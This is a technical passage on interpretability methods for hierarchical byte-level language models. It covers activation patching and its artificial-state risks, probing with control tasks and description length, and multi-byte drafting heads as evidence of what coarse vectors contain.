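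In Gemma-3-27B, the effects of separate swaps did not add up. Swapping the states at all layers changed the rhyme in 85% of completions when done at the rhyme word and in 67% when done at the newline, for a total of 152%. Swapping any single attention head at the newline had no measurable effect, but swapping five together changed the rhyme in 46% of completions, so testing the heads individually would have missed the mechanism.

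Ma and Rui also substituted zeros, and states from an unrelated sentence, at the rhyme word. Both produced the new rhyme at a negligible rate at most, so general disruption does not explain their result. However, as in the other experiments here, the model could access the relevant text in other ways and did not have to compress it into a patch vector.

### Could the swap create an artificial result?

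Patching, like ablation, may put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that several common methods produce such states. They also prove that, for most shapes of data, swapping individual coordinates often enough will always produce them. Suppose the natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle.

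This proof covers swaps of part of a vector. A whole coarse vector from another text is one that the global model actually produced, but it may not fit with the decoder's other inputs. In a model without a bypass, it always fits when the local bytes match, so the objection doesn't apply, because the same combination occurred in A's run.

With a bypass, the decoder may receive a coarse vector computed from a text about Paris together with byte vectors computed from a text about Milan. In NCP-ArchPreview, this conflict cannot arise without a swap, because the module computes its prediction from the same token states that the decoder reads. The effect of the swap there measures how the decoder resolves a conflict that never occurred in training.

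Grant and colleagues consider an unnatural state harmless if the later layers ignore the unusual part, at least for claims about the model's overall behaviour. They also give two examples of harm. In a small artificial network, real inputs of class A activate the first or second of three units. A patch that adds the average difference between the classes makes the network classify class-B inputs as class A, as the experimenter expected, but for one input it does so through the third unit, which no real input activates. The result appears to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use. In the other example, a patch that looks harmless in one context makes the network predict a third, wrong class in another.

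*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that patching can work only if the internal states are structured systematically, so that replacing one changes the behaviour accordingly instead of making it collapse. By this reasoning, a swap that reliably produces the donor's answer is good evidence that the vector encodes that answer in a form the decoder can use. The evidence is not conclusive, because a swap can produce the specific, expected answer in an unnatural way, as the first artificial network shows.

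Some proposed remedies keep the patched state close to natural ones. One projects it onto the region that real states occupy, which makes the false confirmation disappear in the artificial network. For methods that learn which directions of a vector to swap, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls each patched vector towards the average of real vectors with the intended content. In a synthetic test, replacing the usual objective with a version of this penalty cut the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating unused pathways but does not remove it, and recommend reporting the distance and repeating the swap in several contexts.

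Smaller edits can help explain an effect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that only delete the original concept, only add the new one, or do both. Such edits could show whether a coarse vector changes the answer by supplying "Paris" or only by no longer supplying "Milan". But they are more open to the objection that the edited vector, such as one with a concept removed, may resemble nothing the global model produces.

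For whole coarse vectors, a simpler safeguard is to include a donor with the same answer. *Beyond Visual Memory* included donors with a different image but the same correct answer. Here the donor would be another text in which Ann lives in Milan, with different early wording but the same local bytes. Copying its vector into B's run should leave the prediction at "M". If the probability of "M" falls sharply, the mismatch between the vector and the bypass is causing damage, and the experimenter cannot attribute the whole effect of the Paris swap to the city.

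## What fine detail can be read out of a coarse vector?

Activation patching tests one fact at a time and needs a matched pair of texts for each. A probe can test for a property across thousands of ordinary texts without changing the model's computation. The probe is a small predictor trained to predict a property of the text, such as the last letter the model has read, from an internal vector. If it succeeds on new texts, the vector holds information about that property in a form that this kind of predictor can extract.

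No published study appears to have trained probes on the coarse vectors of BLT or H-Net. The closest evidence from hierarchical models is a list of the tokens that the Block Transformer's context vectors resemble, and the acceptance rates of models that draft several bytes from one coarse vector. The controls for such readings come from ordinary language models.

### Training a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether LOCAL64's coarse vectors preserve spelling. The target could be the last byte of the patch the global model has just read. The auditor runs the model on many documents, saves each coarse vector with the correct byte, and trains a probe to predict the byte from the vector. The model's weights stay fixed (the vectors are "frozen"), so training changes only the probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's 1,024 numbers for each of the 256 byte values and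 turns the sums into probabilities. A more flexible probe adds one or two hidden layers between the vector and these sums.

The auditor has to score the probe on documents it never saw in training, because vectors from the same document share names and phrases that the probe could memorise. The score also needs a baseline. A simple one is to always guess a space, which is right for roughly one byte in six of English prose. A probe trained on vectors from an untrained copy of the model is a stricter baseline, because random weights scramble the input but rarely destroy the information in it.

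The choice of target decides what a success means.

| Target | What success shows | What a fair baseline needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes of the patch just read | The vector preserves recent spelling | The text that the bypass carries |
| Bytes of the next patch | The vector carries a forecast | Recent text, including the patch just read |
| Earlier text, such as a name 1,000 bytes back | The vector preserves distant detail | Recent text, which may give the name away |

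Information about the patch just read is easy to mistake for a forecast of the next one. If the patch just read ends in "q", a probe can predict that the next one starts with "u" without any forecast from the global model. The two scores also have different limits. A probe can score perfectly on the last patch if the vector preserves it, but its score on the next patch is limited by how predictable the text is, just as even the best possible forecast of a fair coin flip is wrong half the time.

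### The gain in bits

To find what the vector adds, the auditor can use the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues and compare two probes that both receive the local text, one with the coarse vector and one without. The gain is

gain = average log₂ p(target | local text, vector) − average log₂ p(target | local text)

This estimates the conditional usable information for that class of probe. For LOCAL64, the local text should be the last 127 bytes, because the decoder can reach those bytes without the coarse vector. With a shorter baseline, the estimate would include information that the bypass also supplies.

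Here is an invented example for a patch of four bytes. Each probe also sees the true earlier bytes of the patch.

| Byte | Loss with local text only, bits | Loss with the vector added, bits | Gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Whole patch | 6.2 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

The vector adds 1.9 bits per patch, or 0.475 bits per byte. The probes' gains can be summed only because each probe is given the earlier bytes. In the earlier example of "at", "by", "in" and "to", the vector supplies two bits. If each letter had its own probe and neither probe was given the other letter, each would gain two bits, and the sum would be four.

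### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A flexible probe with plenty of training data can learn almost anything from a vector that identifies the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with random labels. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task selectivity.

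| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

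The control score, which is a probe's accuracy on random tags, depends on the vectors as well as the probe. In an experiment reported in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. This contradicts an assumption behind *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey that treats high selectivity as a sign that the vector encodes the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects instead that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so a probe need only memorise a list.

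For an auditor interested in spelling, a high control score is useful in itself. A probe can learn a random label for each word only if the vector identifies the word. If a probe on coarse vectors learned random labels for patches, the vectors would have to contain enough fine detail to distinguish those patches. The patches would need to recur, however, because a probe can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data, as Hewitt and Liang point out, and many eight-byte patches would be missing. It would be more practical to assign labels to the last two bytes.

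Position can also inflate a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict from an ordinary transformer's internal state whether the model will succeed. If success is more common at some positions in the reasoning, a probe could score well just by detecting which position a state came from. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking 1). For coarse vectors, the same shuffle should hold the position in the document fixed. It should also hold patch length fixed if it varies, because BLT's long patches occur in predictable text and length alone could therefore reveal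 something about the content.

The last control is for familiar words. A probe that outputs "Tuesday" may have found only enough information in the vector to recognise the word, and learned its spelling from other examples. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), linear probes estimated how many times each character appeared in a text from the last token's vector in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer. They did best on normal words and special symbols, worse on misspelled words and worst on random letters. Passwords are more like random letters, so an auditor should test a probe on random strings before claiming that it could recover a password.

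Researchers can also remove the regularities from the model's own training text, as *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) does in studying the vectors of subword tokens. In one condition, it replaces the letters with random ones, which eliminates all regularity in spelling. If probes still succeeded, they would be using something other than spelling patterns the model had learned.

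### Counting the effort as well as the errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a property is to learn from the vectors as well as how accurately a probe finally predicts it. Imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. They start with identical untrained probes. Alice sends the first small block of labels at full price, log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train their probes on that block, and Alice uses the resulting probabilities to encode the next block more cheaply. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels:

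total bits = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | vectors)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on everything sent so far. If the vectors encode the property simply, the probe learns it from a few examples and most of the labels take few bits to send. If the probe has to memorise thousands of exceptions, the number of bits per label stays high for longer.

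Another version of the method directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and the two versions gave similar results. The table shows the figures from this version for a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
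| Word embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

For the first contextual layer, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. Averaged over the 950,000 training labels, that is about 0.5 bits per label for the random tags and 0.09 for the real ones. In the word-embedding layer, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags still have the shorter description length.

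On average, the description length cannot fall below the uncertainty about the labels that remains given the vectors, so the average saving relative to the labels' own entropy never overstates the mutual information. The gain over local text can be overstated, however. If the probe with only local text learns slowly, its code is longer than necessary, and the coarse vector appears to add more information than it does.

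### Which tokens do the Block Transformer's vectors resemble?

Ho and colleagues read the Block Transformer's context embeddings without training a probe. From each embedding, the model makes extra vectors called prefixes, which share a space with the decoder's token embeddings. So they could list the three tokens nearest to each of two prefixes, which they did for a model with 1.2 billion non-embedding parameters.

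The second prefix usually resembled the last token of the block just read. After a block ending in "city", its nearest tokens were "City", "City" and "city" (the vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a leading space). After a block ending in "28", its nearest tokens were "28", "28" and "30". The first prefix matched nothing meaningful. Its nearest tokens were common words such as "the" and "and", the end-of-text marker, or fragments such as "iding".

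It makes sense for the model to send the last token, because that token strongly limits what can follow and the decoder has no bypass that would supply it. TurboMamba's much smaller global model apparently passed the last token along less well. The published list covers only seven short passages, but the pattern is clear in nearly all of them.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the embedding compresses the earlier context rather than outlining the next block, and that the first prefix carries the more general information. The evidence for this is weaker, because a forecast that assigns probabilities to several continuations wouldn't closely resemble any one token and would look just as meaningless in the list. The decoder does seem to read the first prefix, since later tokens in the block tend to attend to it more.

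A nearest-token list can miss most of what a vector contains. Suppose a prefix has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with "city" and less with every other token. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, unrelated vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.3 is a clear match. But the component along "city" accounts for only 0.3² = 9% of the prefix's squared length. The other 91% could encode the language, the subject and a person's name without any of these appearing in the list. The method also returns three tokens even when none is close, and Ho and colleagues' list doesn't include the distances.

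In their test with the hidden seven-digit number, the context embeddings carried about 23 bits that a list of single tokens would be a poor way to find. A much better test on the same model would be to train probes for each of the previous four and next four tokens and measure their gain against local text.

### Recovering the text itself

When a probe's target is an entire passage, the probe is a text generator used to reconstruct the passage from the vector. Its score can overstate what the vector contains, because a good generator can complete familiar phrases by itself. If the vector conveys only "Yours sinc", the generator will supply "erely". The fair baseline is the same generator's score without the vector, again measured in bits.

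Cola2 has an encoder and decoder trained for nearly this purpose. Guo and colleagues found that reconstruction accuracy stayed above 99.5% in every training mix they tried, even when only 10% of training blocks had clean latents. The decoder can also attend to earlier tokens, which helps with predictable words, but it could hardly reach 99.5% without detailed information from the latents.

This shows that a short vector can identify a couple of tokens almost perfectly, and Shao and colleagues' autoencoder did the same for four tokens. But it is weak evidence about a stream trained to predict, because Cola2's encoder is trained to preserve the tokens it reads. MEGABYTE's global model also reads the last patch, but training rewards it for keeping those bytes only if they help predict later ones.

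Cola2's results show that a latent can preserve spelling and still be poor for prediction. Across the training mixes, reconstruction stayed above 99.5% while accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, ranged from 39.5% to 44.7%. In an earlier configuration, training on reconstruction alone gave a LAMBADA accuracy of 15.7%. When Guo and colleagues added an objective of predicting tokens hidden from the encoder, accuracy rose to 25.2% or 26.5%, depending on the form of the objective.

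### Drafting several bytes from one vector

To generate text faster, some models have a head trained to predict several future bytes from one coarse vector. This head also acts as a probe of what the vector contains. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) adds such a head to a model with 373 million parameters and patches of about three bytes. The ordinary decoder predicts the next byte, and the new head predicts the bytes after it in parallel from copies of the latest coarse vector, so it cannot use one drafted byte to predict another. The ordinary decoder then checks the draft and accepts bytes up to the first disagreement.

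On summarisation and two translation tasks, the ordinary decoder accepted about 80% of the drafted bytes when the head proposed three and about 46% when it proposed seven. Proposing four more bytes therefore raised the number accepted per draft only from about 2.4 to 3.2. The head learned to write patches of about three bytes, so part of the decline in the acceptance rate may come from drafting more bytes than it was trained to write.

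Kallini and colleagues tested longer drafts with three-billion-parameter versions of BLT. In one method, the normal local decoder continues past the end of the patch, writing one byte at a time without a new coarse vector. In the other, separately trained decoders fill a block of blank positions in a single step. The full model checks both kinds of draft. These are the results for French-to-English translation.

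| Bytes drafted | Accepted, written one at a time | Accepted, written in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.9% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 84.6% |
| 16 | 69.9% | 60.3% |

When the decoder writes one byte at a time, these rates amount to 3.8, 7.0 and 11.2 accepted bytes. If the drafts start in similar places, about 79% of bytes 5 to 8 and 53% of bytes 9 to 16 are accepted. A byte counts only if every earlier byte in the draft was right, so the rate of agreement at any one position may be higher than these figures. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the full model accepted 88.0% of 16-byte drafts.

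A BLT coarse vector may not describe the next eleven bytes by itself, because the decoder also attends to the earlier text, including the French sentence if it is within reach. In the one-at-a-time method, the decoder reads its own draft too, so once it has written "transla", it can predict "tion" with little help from the coarse vector. In the one-step method, the decoder has no draft to read and still gets most of eight bytes right, but it too has the earlier text. Owodunni and colleagues' head has access to less context, although it also receives the pooled patch vectors from before the global model, so information can bypass that model.

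Acceptance also differs from accuracy, because it measures agreement with what the full model would have written, whether or not that matches any real text. Owodunni and colleagues compared their head with simpler heads that predict each byte independently. When the models accepted any byte drafted with at least 90% confidence, the simpler heads had more bytes accepted but did worse on the tasks at comparable speed, so their high-confidence predictions were often wrong.

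To make these numbers useful as probe scores, an experimenter could repeat the drafts with the coarse vector removed or replaced by an older one, and measure how much the loss rises at each distance. This control would take little compute. For Owodunni and colleagues' head, the result would still apply only to a model trained with such a head, because the training also adjusts the global model and encourages the coarse vectors to describe several bytes ahead. For an ordinary hierarchical model, an auditor would have to train the head afterwards, with the global model frozen.

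### Readable information the model ignores

A successful probe shows that a detail can be extracted from a vector, but not that the decoder extracts it. In Ma and Rui's rhyming experiments, for example, probes could find the coming rhyme in two models that hardly responded to a swap at the same position. A detail may remain in a vector because training didn't remove it, or because later layers use it for something else.

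Cola2 provides a rough measure of unused information. Guo and colleagues froze the encoder, which fixed the latents, and trained the decoder further to predict hidden tokens. LAMBADA accuracy rose from 28.9% to 31.1%. The decoder must have improved by making better use of information it already received, through the latents or from the earlier tokens. Accuracy reached 35.2% when the encoder could change too.

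Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, found a much larger gap in how well models use spelling. They trained small hierarchical models on CUTE, a set of character tasks such as inserting a letter into a word. The 24-layer design closest to BLT scored 92.0% when trained on those tasks alone, but only 17.8% when they made up 1% of the training data. A model without a hierarchy scored 97.5% and 55.8% in the same two conditions. The hierarchical design can therefore use character information when training concentrates on it, but mostly failed to after more general training. This is only an analogy to probing, because the training changed the entire model and byte information could also bypass the coarse vectors.

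Attention patterns can narrow down where a model reads from. Wang and colleagues asked their flat byte transformer to copy strings of words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, several consecutive output bytes attended to the same few positions, near the ends of the original words. The model seems to collect each word's spelling at those positions, much as a patch vector would. But attention doesn't show what information the model takes from them, and Wang and colleagues say that attention alone doesn't establish that these vectors are enough for the later computation.

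To find out whether the decoder uses a property, the auditor has to follow the probe with an intervention, such as swapping coarse vectors. Information the decoder doesn't use can still be valuable for monitoring. For example, a probe that reliably detects a hidden instruction in the coarse stream is useful even if the decoder reads that instruction from the bypass. But further training could erase the unused copy without changing the model's behaviour.

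### When a probe finds nothing

If a probe fails to recover a detail, that is weak evidence that the coarse stream lacks it. The probe may be too simple, as a linear probe is for the XOR of two bits. It may have had too few training examples, especially for something as rare as a password. Or the detail may be spread over several coarse vectors while the probe reads only one.

Timing is a less obvious reason. In the hidden-number test, the Block Transformer's global model processes the question before it produces the context embedding for the answer. It can retrieve the number then from its internal states for earlier blocks, so the coarse vectors for the essay text in between need not contain it. An auditor who probed only those vectors might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the number could not reach the output. The probe has to cover the positions where the model would use the information,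 on texts where that information is useful.

Failure on a task also doesn't prove that the information is missing. One of Edman and Fraser's 12-layer models has only two layers that work on individual bytes, one at each end, and it scored 0.0% on CUTE even when trained only on that task. The bytes were available throughout, because the model carries a vector for every byte from the first layer to the last. Letting attention in the ten middle layers work on bytes raised the score to 64.0%.

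An auditor can make a negative result more convincing by planting random strings of known length in the test texts, in places where the model demonstrably uses them later. If the probe recovers 20-bit strings but not 80-bit ones, its failure to find a twelve-character password means very little. If it recovers planted passwords of the same kind nearly every time, a failure on the real texts is fairly good evidence that the vectors do not hold one in a similar form.
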